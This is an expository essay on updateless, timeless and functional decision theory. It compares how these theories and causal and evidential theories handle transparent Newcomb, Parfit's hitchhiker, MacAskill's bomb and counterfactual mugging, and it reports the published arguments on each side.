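An updateless agent that sees a full box has to supply the value of S("full"), which is used in both the forecast and the choice. If it returns "two boxes" and the predictor is right, the box is empty, so the agent physically acts on S("empty") and S("full") runs only inside the forecast. That answer still costs the agent a million dollars. Given that the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, returning "one box" is worth $990,010 and returning "two boxes" is worth $11,000.

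An agent that sees a million dollars in the large box evaluates taking both boxes by considering a situation in which the large box is probably empty. It doesn't expect the money to vanish if it takes both boxes. It believes the large box is full, but it doesn't use that belief to rule out the cases in which the box is empty.

According to MacDermott and colleagues, an FDT agent takes one box because it doesn't update, not because of FDT's unusual notion of dependence, since an updateless causal agent also takes one box.

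### What the predictor has to forecast

The words "on seeing it full" are easy to leave out. Schwarz does so, and has the demon fill the box if she has predicted that the participant will take one box. But the participant sees the result of the forecast before choosing, and may respond to it. Whether the forecast comes true then depends on the policy:

| Policy | If she forecasts one box and fills it | If she forecasts two boxes and leaves it empty |
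|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Right | Wrong |
| Always take both | Wrong | Right |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Right | Right |
| Take both if full, one if empty | Wrong | Wrong |

An agent with the policy in the last row falsifies every forecast. No predictor can be right about it 99 per cent of the time, however well she understands it, because announcing the forecast changes what the agent does. With the policy in the third row, either forecast would come true. The predictor could leave the box empty every time and never make a mistake, so her accuracy doesn't determine whether this agent gets $1,000 or $1,000,000.

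Drescher's condition removes both difficulties. The predictor considers only what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and every policy in the table specifies this. She can fill the box for the agents in the first and third rows and leave it empty for the others without contradiction. A small drawback is that when she leaves the box empty, nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a full one, so her 99 per cent accuracy is partly a claim about choices that never take place.

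MacDermott and colleagues distinguish a predictor who forecasts the agent's decision rule from one who forecasts the decision itself. In their diagram, an arrow runs from the forecast to the decision because the agent observes the forecast. If the forecast also depended on the decision, the diagram would contain a loop. The forecast can depend on the decision rule without creating one, because the rule is in place before both the forecast and the decision.

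### A ride out of the desert

Many people who would take both boxes feel differently about a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000 and, in the usual telling, cares only about its life and its money. Should the agent pay once it reaches the city?

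A causal agent sees nothing more to gain by paying. An evidential agent already knows it is safe, so learning that it had lost $1,000 would only be bad news. If either agent can foresee this, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it where it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to the one with transparent boxes, and the payoffs bear them out:

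| In the desert | Value | With the boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver helps, agent pays | −$1,000 | Full box, agent takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Driver helps, agent doesn't pay | $0 | Full box, agent takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Driver leaves | −$1,000,000 | Empty box, agent takes both | $1,000 |

Each value on the right is $1,001,000 higher than its counterpart on the left, and adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which choice is best. On the left, a policy of paying is worth −$10,990 and a policy of refusing is worth −$990,000, a difference of $979,010. The corresponding values on the right, $990,010 and $11,000, differ by the same amount.

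Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might pay the driver but take both boxes because the prospect of death holds their attention in the first story and the visible money holds it in the second. Refusing to pay also means betraying someone who has saved your life. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a story is told deserve little trust. A critic could agree, but decide that a purely selfish agent should take both boxes and also keep its $1,000 once it reaches the city.

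### Where the timeless agent stands

The 2010 paper on TDT does not specify how observations enter the calculation, but Yudkowsky had discussed the hitchhiker the year before. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) he includes it among the problems that TDT solves and that both CDT and EDT lose. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), which began as a reply to Drescher, contains the reasoning. Both posts give the same formula. The agent chooses the action A that maximises

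Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes O and the boxed arrow stands for "if it were the case that …, then …".

When a timeless agent considers an option, it sets its output to that option and recalculates everything downstream, including consequences it has already observed. In the city, the agent therefore reasons that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert, so it pays. Yudkowsky adds that the agent needs no prior commitment, and would pay even if the driver had made her forecast without its knowledge, provided it has good reason to think that she was really predicting it.

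The answer depends on the order of two operations:

- Suppose the agent first sets its decision node and *then* conditions on being in the city. It discards every case in which the driver left it behind, compares −$1,000 with $0, and refuses to pay.
- Suppose it first conditions on what it has seen, *then* sets the node and recalculates what lies downstream. Its rescue is downstream, so the rescue becomes uncertain again. If the agent still thinks the driver is 99 per cent reliable, it compares −$10,990 with −$990,000 and pays.

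The formula for TDT in the previous section, E(U | do(C = a), x), follows the first order. Yudkowsky's treatment of the hitchhiker requires the second, so the formula does not fit the theory when the observation x is itself a consequence of the decision. He tells the agent to condition on the known initial conditions of its computation, which include its memory of the ride by the time it reaches the city. Because that memory is also a consequence of the decision, his wording leaves unclear whether the agent should hold it fixed or recalculate it. His example shows which he intends, but he does not say how to treat such facts in general.

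Neither post mentions transparent boxes. If the hitchhiker problem is equivalent to the transparent-box problem, Yudkowsky's rule should lead a timeless agent to take one box, because the contents of the large box depend on its decision, just as the rescue does. An agent following the "updateful FDT" of MacDermott and colleagues, however, takes both boxes. The hitchhiker problem is therefore evidence against equating TDT with updateful FDT, despite their similarities, but it is hard to say more without a formal version of TDT.

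On this reading, the timeless and updateless agents agree in both problems. Yudkowsky still regarded UDT as the stranger theory, because its followers set aside nearly every fact they have learned. A timeless agent sets aside only facts that depend on its own output. The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on that output, so the two agents can disagree when paying would benefit only a branch they know isn't real.

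### The case for one box

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their defence with precommitment. If a causal or evidential agent knew in advance that it would face the transparent boxes, it would bind itself to take only one. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, while an agent following FDT gets the same benefit without binding itself.

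This argument appeals to people who have no attachment to EDT. Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists. They argued that committing to one box is valuable, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes.

A causal agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure will replace CDT for future problems of this kind, but will keep using it for any problem in which the predictor has already made her forecast. In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and chooses to act like a timeless agent wherever its new code has effects after 7 a.m., and like a causal agent wherever a predictor examined it earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if following it leads agents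 to abandon it. They report that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time and call it rational.

The strongest argument from FDT's defenders is that agents who take one box get richer. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. They argue that the optimal action in one of these cases is causally dominated. A causal theorist will deny that such an action can be optimal. The disagreement is easier to see in a case where the dominated action is fatal.

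### A bomb in the free box

The philosopher William MacAskill devised such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect or later problem to prepare for.

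Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an agent that follows FDT takes Left and burns.

Let D be the dollar value the agent places on avoiding this death, and suppose that the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb. If the agent's policy is to take Left, there is a bomb only when the predictor errs, so the expected cost is D/10²⁴. If its policy is to pay for Right, the bomb is almost always there and the agent almost always pays, so the expected cost is about $100. For an agent that values its life at a billion dollars, the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁵. The two policies cost the same when D is about $10²⁶, so only an agent that values its life at more than that, or refuses to put any finite price on it, has an ex ante reason to pay.

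The bomb is a harder test than the transparent boxes. An agent with a policy of taking one box sees a full box 99 times in 100, and the $1,000 it leaves behind is small compared with what the policy has earned it. An agent with a policy of taking Left almost never sees a bomb. If it does see one and is about to take Left, it can infer that the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion, and its policy has done it no good in the only situation it will ever face.

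MacAskill argues against the choice using a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent that is certain which state the world is in and what each action would yield should choose the action that yields the most. One could object that a careful agent is never completely certain of anything it sees. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

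Some commenters on his post blamed the horror of the example. One pointed out that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err more often. If she errs 1 per cent of the time, always taking Left, even when it contains the fine, costs $10 on average, while paying for Right whenever Left contains the fine costs $99. Always taking Left remains the better policy until her error rate reaches one in eleven. This version is much less shocking, but MacAskill's principle still applies, because an agent that can see the fine still chooses to lose $1,000 when it could have lost $100.

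### What the simulation saw

MacAskill does not say what the predictor showed her simulation, and the updateless agent's choice depends on it.

Suppose the simulation saw an empty Left box. Almost any agent would then take Left, which is free and harmless, and the predictor would leave out the bomb. A bomb could appear only through an error, regardless of how the agent would respond to one, so the Left policy no longer protects the agent. The updateless agent multiplies both $100 and D by the same tiny probability, finds D larger, and takes Right. One commenter on the post makes this point and concludes that UDT has no difficulty with this version.

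If the simulation saw the bomb and the note, the agent's response to the bomb determines whether there is likely to be one, and the comparison with $10²⁶ applies. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, states the case in a way that allows only this reading, because its predictor forecasts what the agent would choose in exactly this situation, including the bomb.

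If she instead forecasts what the agent will actually do, the problem becomes circular, because the agent's choice may depend on whether it sees a bomb, and whether it sees one depends on her forecast. Either forecast would be correct for an agent that takes Right on seeing a bomb and Left otherwise, and neither would be correct for an agent that does the reverse.

If the predictor never erred, an agent that takes Left would never see the bomb, so a story in which it sees one and takes Left would contradict itself. Abram Demski, who works on these theories and commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, concludes from this that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls its *construction*. In Bomb, the construction has to include the predictor's error rate so that an agent that takes Left can get into the situation. With an error rate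 included, the problem also supplies the prior probabilities that an updateless agent uses to judge its policy.

MacAskill could accept this account of how the agent ended up facing a bomb and still deny that it matters to an agent who can see the bomb.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill thinks defenders of FDT have answered a different question. One can evaluate acts, characters, rules or decision procedures, and the best procedure may sometimes produce an act that is not the best available. He thinks the claim that agents following FDT "get more utility" is mostly about procedures, and that the comparison with CDT and EDT is misplaced because those theories are about acts.

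MacAskill proposes a *global* causal decision theory, which evaluates everything by its expected effects. The right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the same goes for dispositions. Someone may therefore be right to become the sort of person who pays the driver, and yet act irrationally in paying her. MacAskill does not consider this paradoxical, because becoming that sort of person and paying the driver are different things.

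Fewer dispositions meet his standard than an updateless agent would adopt. A willingness to pay has good effects in the desert because the driver is about to examine it. But the predictor in Bomb is long dead, so nothing the agent does to its character today can affect her forecast. Global CDT therefore gives no reason to acquire the Left disposition after her death, just as the agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. does not cater to predictors who examined it earlier.

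Schwarz makes the same objection using a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. An agent following FDT refuses because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

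He also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among agents who see the same contents in the large box, whether a million dollars or nothing, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more than followers of FDT. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz agrees that this matters to an engineer who wants to build a successful agent. But which agent succeeds depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents that use FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. MacAskill replies that they have not managed to define that class.

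The engineer could also build a causal agent with different motives. If it is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, it will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and if it cares about its twin, it will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz would build this kind of agent. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never occur in a world like ours.

Another of his cases is meant to show that FDT doesn't even meet the engineer's standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. An engineer designing the son alone would not want this, because the son's disposition did not help cause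 his birth. The case depends on treating the father's and son's decisions as outputs of one function, which a defender of FDT could dispute if the two men had different beliefs or desires.

### The defenders' replies

In a reply defending UDT, Demski accepts the choice of Left and denies that it is bizarre. UDT has a clear standard of success, expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem, and Left does better by that standard. Demski compares the agent that meets the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost. The gambler cannot reasonably call the bet foolish because he now knows the result.

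The comparison is not exact, because the gambler has already placed his bet, while the agent can still take Right and live. Demski's answer has to be that the predictor sets the bomb for agents that would take Right at this point, so the freedom to back out makes the bomb likely. This is true of the policy, but it leaves open whether an agent that knows the forecast has failed should care.

MacAskill had anticipated the appeal to the prior. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tastes both avocado and hummus and finds that she prefers hummus. Judged by her prior, it seems, she should still order avocado. Demski replies that this confuses a choice with a policy. By her prior, the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" does better than the policy "order avocado whatever happens", and following it means ordering hummus. Updating and following the best policy lead to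 the same order here because nobody's forecast of her order affects her other prospects.

Several commenters used the hitchhiker problem to object to MacAskill's appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs. If the driver never makes a mistake, an agent in the city knows everything relevant, namely that paying costs $1,000 and not paying costs nothing, so under the principle it should not pay. Anyone who thinks that paying is rational must therefore reject or restrict the principle, and can no longer use its general form to argue against taking Left. The objection doesn't work against MacAskill himself, because he considers paying the driver an irrational act that comes from a good disposition.

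Demski also doubts that separating acts from procedures settles the matter. When the question is which procedure to use for later problems, CDT and EDT would often recommend FDT, while FDT would recommend itself. He wants the best procedure to choose the best policy, and the best policy to consist of the best acts. MacAskill and Schwarz see no reason why this should hold. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from August 2025, assumes that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem once the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. A causal theorist can accept that they do and still reject one-boxing, since the dispute is over whether such dependence should guide an act at all. Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdicts from premises that both sides accept.

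### Earlier accounts of binding

Philosophers had debated whether agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act before these exchanges began, and Yudkowsky and Soares list David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham among their forerunners. Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010) argues against a common defence of standard decision theory, which says that if a rule leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability rather than in the rule. One alternative is a rule that tells an agent to do now whatever it would earlier have bound itself to do. If "earlier" means before the agent has any evidence about the forecast, this rule is close to UDT, and the agent takes Left.

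Gauthier's position in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) is more limited. He holds that it can be rational to keep an assurance even when the agent would gain more by breaking it, but only if giving and keeping the assurance leaves the agent better off than never giving it. By that test the hitchhiker should pay, because it is alive and only $1,000 poorer. An agent that sees a full box should take only that box, for the same reason. But an agent that takes Left on seeing the bomb does far worse than if it had never adopted that policy, so under an extension of Gauthier's test it could rationally take Right.

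This matches what many people want to say about the three cases, but a predictor who knows that the agent reasons this way will forecast Right and set the bomb, and the agent will pay $100 almost every time.

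## Counterfactual mugging, or paying after a lost coin toss

In counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked to give up money when its willingness to pay has gained it nothing. By contrast, an agent willing to leave $1,000 behind and take only the full transparent box is a million dollars richer for it, and a hitchhiker willing to pay the driver is alive because of it. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor tells the agent that she tossed a fair coin, that it landed tails, and that she is therefore asking for $100. If the coin had landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. She always predicts correctly and never lies. The question is whether the agent should pay.

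Nesov adds three conditions that rule out easy reasons to pay. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. It will never meet the predictor again. The coin is also deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so an agent might pay to benefit a version of itself in a branch where the coin landed heads. With a deterministic coin, nearly all branches show tails, so almost no version of the agent collects the $10,000.

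### The two sums

Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

refuse on tails: $0

After the agent has updated on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. This calculation and the one made before the toss are both correct, and the dispute is about which should guide the choice. The dispute arises even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike, the policy of paying is better before the toss by $5,000 × (2r − 1) − $50, which is positive whenever r is above 50.5 per cent.

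MacAskill's bomb raised a similar conflict, but an agent with a policy of taking Left sees a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases. In counterfactual mugging, half of all payers have to pay. The predictor asks payers and refusers equally often, so among agents that see tails, payers always end up $100 poorer than refusers. Payers do better only when the average includes tosses that landed heads.

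Two programming exercises isolate the disagreement. In each, the agent submits a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 0 has no effect. In the first exercise, printing 1 costs $100. In the second, printing 1 is equally likely to win $10,000 or lose $100. An agent that wants only money should print 0 in the first exercise and 1 in the second. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails has to decide which exercise it is doing.

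A commenter on Nesov's post gives a more familiar example. A company is selling its last two $100 lottery tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Several people thought you should give Bob his $100, but others pointed out that you have to go on living near him, and that nothing in the story makes the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him after a loss. Bob has also spent money on your behalf, which the predictor has not.

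### Dai's program for the case

Dai uses counterfactual mugging as his first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He swaps the two sides of the coin, so in his version the predictor asks for money on *heads* and may pay out on *tails*. With the names shortened, his program looks like this:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":      # predictor asks for $100
        if S("heads") == "pay":
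            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails":      # predictor may give $10,000
        if predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent gives the two runs, P("heads") and P("tails"), a weight of one half each. Suppose it now receives the input "heads", which means that it has lost the toss. It has to choose the value of S("heads"):

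| | Balance after P("heads") | Balance after P("tails") | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S("heads") = "pay" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| S("heads") = "refuse" | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is again $4,950, and the agent pays.

An agent that updated on its input would stop considering P("tails"), because the input rules out that run. Dai's agent still considers it, because the forecast in P("tails") depends on the value of S("heads").

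Dai doesn't specify the code inside `predict`, and the agent has to use its mathematical intuition to estimate how closely the forecast follows its answer. Even if the connection is loose, paying is better on average as long as it raises the probability of the forecast "pay" by more than one percentage point.

The program also counts every dollar equally. The agent starts with $100, so paying leaves it with nothing. If its last $100 were worth far more to it than the next $10,000, it would refuse to pay even if it judged the bet by its prior, out of ordinary caution rather than because of updating.

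### Why a timeless agent keeps its $100

In Nesov's version, a timeless agent's diagram has a node for the result of its computation, which is either "pay on tails" or "refuse on tails". Arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast. The coin has its own node, and the agent's money depends on the coin, the act and the forecast.

Before the toss, setting the decision node to "pay" also sets the forecast to "pay", and the agent expects to gain $4,950. After seeing tails, the agent fixes the coin node at tails. Setting its decision node to "pay" still changes the forecast, but the forecast affects the money only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay.

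Unlike the hitchhiker's rescue, the result of the coin toss does not depend on anything the agent decides. The agent therefore cannot go back to treating the result as uncertain, whether it conditions on tails before or after setting its decision node.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap in July 2009, in a post called *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. In his version, the predictor asks for $1,000 on heads and gives $1,000,000 on tails if she predicted that the agent would pay on heads, so a policy of paying is worth $499,500 on average. He was sure that the agent should pay, but admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. Informally, he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and then carry out that decision even though he did know. But he had no formal account of how a choice in one state of knowledge should settle a choice in another.

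Dai's post appeared less than a month later. Six days after that, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai's updateless theory might have solved one of TDT's open problems, presumably this one.

One can make a timeless agent pay by changing the diagram to show two worlds, one for each side of the coin, and having the agent value money in both. When the agent sees tails, it learns only which world it is in, and its decision still affects the payout in the other. But TDT does not require the second world. Whoever draws the diagram adds it because they want the agent to care about what happens there, and they could obtain almost any updateless verdict in the same way.

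A diagram of this kind also shows "tails" as a fact about the coin without separately showing the agent *learning* that fact. It therefore doesn't distinguish a plan to pay on learning tails, which has an expected value of $4,950, from the act of paying after learning it, which is worth −$100.

### What a chance to self-modify proves

In counterfactual mugging, a timeless agent is neither *dynamically consistent* nor *reflectively consistent*. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its plans whenever it learns only things that those plans allowed for. It is reflectively consistent if it would keep its decision procedure when given the chance to replace it.

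If someone explained the game to a timeless agent before the toss and offered to rewrite it so that it would pay on tails, the agent would accept at any price below $4,950. That is what it could expect to win after the change, whereas it can now expect nothing because it will refuse to pay on tails. Yudkowsky counts it in favour of TDT that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. By the same standard, the timeless agent's willingness to be rewritten counts against TDT.

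A timeless agent will accept the offer even after the coin has landed and the predictor has made her forecast, provided it has not yet learned the result of the toss. It regards the forecast as depending on its own output. A causal agent does not, so it would decline once the forecast has been made.

Once the timeless agent knows that the coin landed tails, it turns down the offer to be rewritten, because the rewrite would now cost it $100. So if it uses its own judgement to modify itself at noon, it becomes updateless about results it learns after noon but stays updateful about those it already knows. A general change made at noon would cover games it had never heard of, including Nesov's, but the argument gives an agent that never made such a change no reason to pay.

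The argument therefore shows that TDT is unstable, but not that refusing to pay is irrational, since MacAskill's distinction between good dispositions and rational acts applies here too. UDT passes the test almost by definition. An updateless agent already chooses what its prior self would want, so its prior self has nothing to correct, apart from the coordination fault that Dai later fixed. Passing the test won't persuade someone who doesn't already accept that an agent should choose what its prior self would want.

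Yudkowsky's own reason for saying yes is that an agent expecting many such problems would modify itself to pay. Even an updateful agent with many tosses ahead can expect to gain by becoming a payer, since it will win about half of them. Nesov rules out this reason by specifying that the offer is made only once.

### The case for refusing

A refuser can agree that the bet was good before the toss, and that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But the coin landed tails, so the refuser sees no reason to pay $100 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. Repeating the expected-value calculation from before the toss doesn't answer this objection, because the refuser already accepts that calculation.

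People who take one box in Newcomb's problem often say that a rational agent should care about winning, not about following a particular ritual of reasoning. Nesov asks whether handing over the $100 still counts as winning when the benefit is only counterfactual. An agent that refuses can also claim to be winning, since it keeps its $100 and suffers no harm.

The comparison with precommitment also supports refusing to pay. An agent that acts as though it had bound itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem gets the million, but an agent that has seen tails and acts as though it had bound itself to pay only loses $100. It could also refuse under Gauthier's test, because keeping to the policy leaves it worse off than if it had never had one.

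Commenters on Nesov's post raised the stakes. In one version, the predictor would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks the agent to murder 15 people. A reader replied that anyone who seemed to be in this position should suspect that they had gone insane. Another commenter imagined a world in which many people face such choices and the predictor is well known for keeping her word. The commenter found the demand much less uncomfortable in that world and concluded that some of the discomfort had been social. But people there might also expect to meet the predictor again, so their willingness to comply is weak evidence about a one-time request.

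### Consistency and the designer's view

Defenders of paying reply that the updateful agent, which refuses to pay, changes its mind without a reason. Beforehand, it wants its later self to pay if the coin lands tails. When the coin does land tails, it refuses, even though it has learned nothing unexpected and wants money exactly as much as before. By contrast, a shopper who plans to go to the grocer's unless it is closed, and stays at home when she hears that it is closed, has followed her plan.

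The refuser can say that its preferences were always about the money it would actually get. Before the toss it had to consider two possible futures, and now it has only one. Nesov's agent also never made a plan, because it did not know about the game. A defender of paying may answer that this is a weak excuse, since design, learning or evolution shaped the agent before the predictor arrived, and no sharp line separates such shaping from planning ahead. Anyone who reads about counterfactual mugging is also planning ahead, and so has a good reason to become someone who would pay in future games. To persuade someone who faces the request now and has never thought about it, the defender needs the further claim that an agent should do what it *would* have planned, which is the claim in dispute.

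Another reply, in a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, takes the designer's point of view. It describes a hypothetical agent whose creator, with unlimited time, has made a table of the best output for every possible input. The agent looks up its input and returns the output beside it. Next to "lost the toss, asked for $100", the creator would write "pay", because paying in that case had the highest expected value when she wrote the agent's code.

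But a designer who writes the table after the only toss there will ever be, and knows that it landed tails, will write "refuse". The designer's view therefore favours paying only if the designer knows less than the agent will know when it chooses. This is a realistic assumption for someone building an agent that will meet many unknown predictors. It is less clear why an agent should defer to a designer who knew less than it does.

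Defenders of UDT also argue that an agent who updates on tails gives up influence over what happens on heads, because it stops considering that branch. An updateless agent can choose any act on tails that an updateful agent can, but it also takes into account how that choice affects the heads branch. If it can work out all the consequences, not updating can never do worse in expectation under the prior, and sometimes does better. However, this influence is worth having only if the heads branch still matters after the coin lands tails, which someone who refuses to pay denies.

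### A coin toss that payers cannot lose

In 2019, Chris Leong and a forum member writing as cousin_it independently proposed a symmetrical version, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. The predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 either way. She then gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Gain if heads | Gain if tails |
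|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads and the agent treats what it would have done on tails as fixed, refusing leaves it $100 better off, whatever it would have done. The same reasoning applies on tails, so an agent that reasons this way refuses either way and gets nothing. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands. The refuser can no longer object that paying helps only in a branch that didn't happen, because payers end up richer in the actual one.

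The example counts against the idea that an agent may consider only possibilities that fit what it knows and treat its responses in other possibilities as separate matters. But it does not settle Nesov's case, because an updateful agent can pay here without caring about the other branch. It knows that it would reason about heads and tails in the same way, so if it pays on heads, it would almost certainly have paid on tails, and the predictor will give it $10,000 in the real world. A timeless agent whose diagram uses one node for both responses reaches the same conclusion. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails gets no money back through such a link.

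Leong conceded that paying in the symmetrical case does not commit an agent to paying in Nesov's. He suggested breaking the symmetry by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. An agent that always pays would gain $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, but it could not simply assume that it would respond to both requests in the same way, so it would have to compare policies. This change weakens the updateful defence without removing it, since most agents that would pay $100 for $10,000 would also pay $200.

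He returned to the problem in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), which replaces the reward with a threat. The predictor tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would do if it had landed the other way, and seals her prediction in an envelope. She then explains the arrangement and the result of the toss, and asks for $1. After the agent chooses, she opens the envelope. If she predicted a refusal, she does $1,000,000 worth of damage to the agent. However the coin lands, an agent that always refuses loses $1,000,000 and one that always pays loses $1.

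Leong challenges the assumption that an agent should stop caring about worlds in which an observation turned out differently. He quotes the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who holds that every argument for maximising expected utility contains this assumption, and that updatelessness therefore undermines utility theory as a whole. UDT does not require so strong a conclusion, because Dai's agent still maximises expected utility, using its prior probabilities.

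One commenter refused to pay the $1, arguing that the punishment could only come about through a version of himself that does not exist. Another replied that his refusal made the punishment predictable. The predictor would correctly conclude that he would also have refused if the coin had landed the other way, and the damage would be real. This seems right, but it also confirms that the agent's own money is at stake. A different commenter saw no difference between this arrangement and a plain demand for $1 backed by a threat of $1,000,000, and someone who regards the two responses as linked can treat it that way. Another worried that paying would encourage extortion, but Leong ruled this out by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that the predictor will never do it again.

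### Different reasons for paying

Someone with ordinary views about decisions might come to act as UDT recommends for any of four reasons, which do not all apply to the same cases.

An agent that expects to face predictors sometimes may have made a *general commitment* to do whatever it would have wanted, at the time of the commitment, to bind itself to do. If it committed before learning how the coin landed, it pays. The content of the commitment depends on the decision theory the agent held and what it knew at the time, so a causal agent and an evidential agent could make different commitments.

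An agent may also *care about the other branch* for its own sake. It might believe that the branch exists somewhere, or value what happens there even if it does not. If it values a dollar on heads at a fraction w of a dollar in its actual branch, paying is worth w × $10,000 − $100, so any w above one hundredth is enough to make paying worthwhile. But an agent can consistently have w = 0. A defender of paying would have to say what is wrong with those preferences. The symmetrical coin toss does not show this, since an agent with w = 0 can pay there for its own benefit.

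Some people would pay because they might be the predictor's simulation, in which case the real agent could still win the $10,000. Others turn to UDT because every alternative seems flawed. They reject CDT for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, have doubts about EDT, and find that theories which update on self-locating beliefs can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. They can adopt UDT directly and pay without an earlier commitment. But they still need a prior, and their objections to the other theories don't determine which one to use.

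An agent that learns the result the moment it comes into existence has made no earlier commitment, so only the other reasons could lead it to pay. The reasons can also lead to different choices when the "coin" is a fact of arithmetic that the agent could have worked out.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

A 2026 proposal takes this disagreement out of the theory of rational choice. It limits decision theory to the question of which act is best in an agent's present situation, and leaves to a separate *commitment theory* the question of when the agent should hold itself to a different act. The agent makes one general resolution, as early as it can, to act in whatever ways it would have been good to commit to. From then on, it pays out of loyalty to its past self. Supporters of the proposal can agree with a causal theorist that handing over the $100 is irrational by the standards of decision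 theory, and still hand it over.

This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do get up early because they resolved to the night before, even though they would rather stay in bed. It also goes further than MacAskill's global causal theory. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, it can no longer expect any good effects from being disposed to pay in this game, but its past self's commitment still stands.

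Loyalty, however, is easiest to justify when the agent made a real commitment, and Nesov's agent may never have made one. To cover this case, the proposal has to extend loyalty to commitments that a past self *would* have made, and someone who refuses to pay may feel no obligation to keep a promise that nobody gave. The proposal also doesn't specify which past self the agent should obey, which matters because yesterday's self may have known things that last year's did not.

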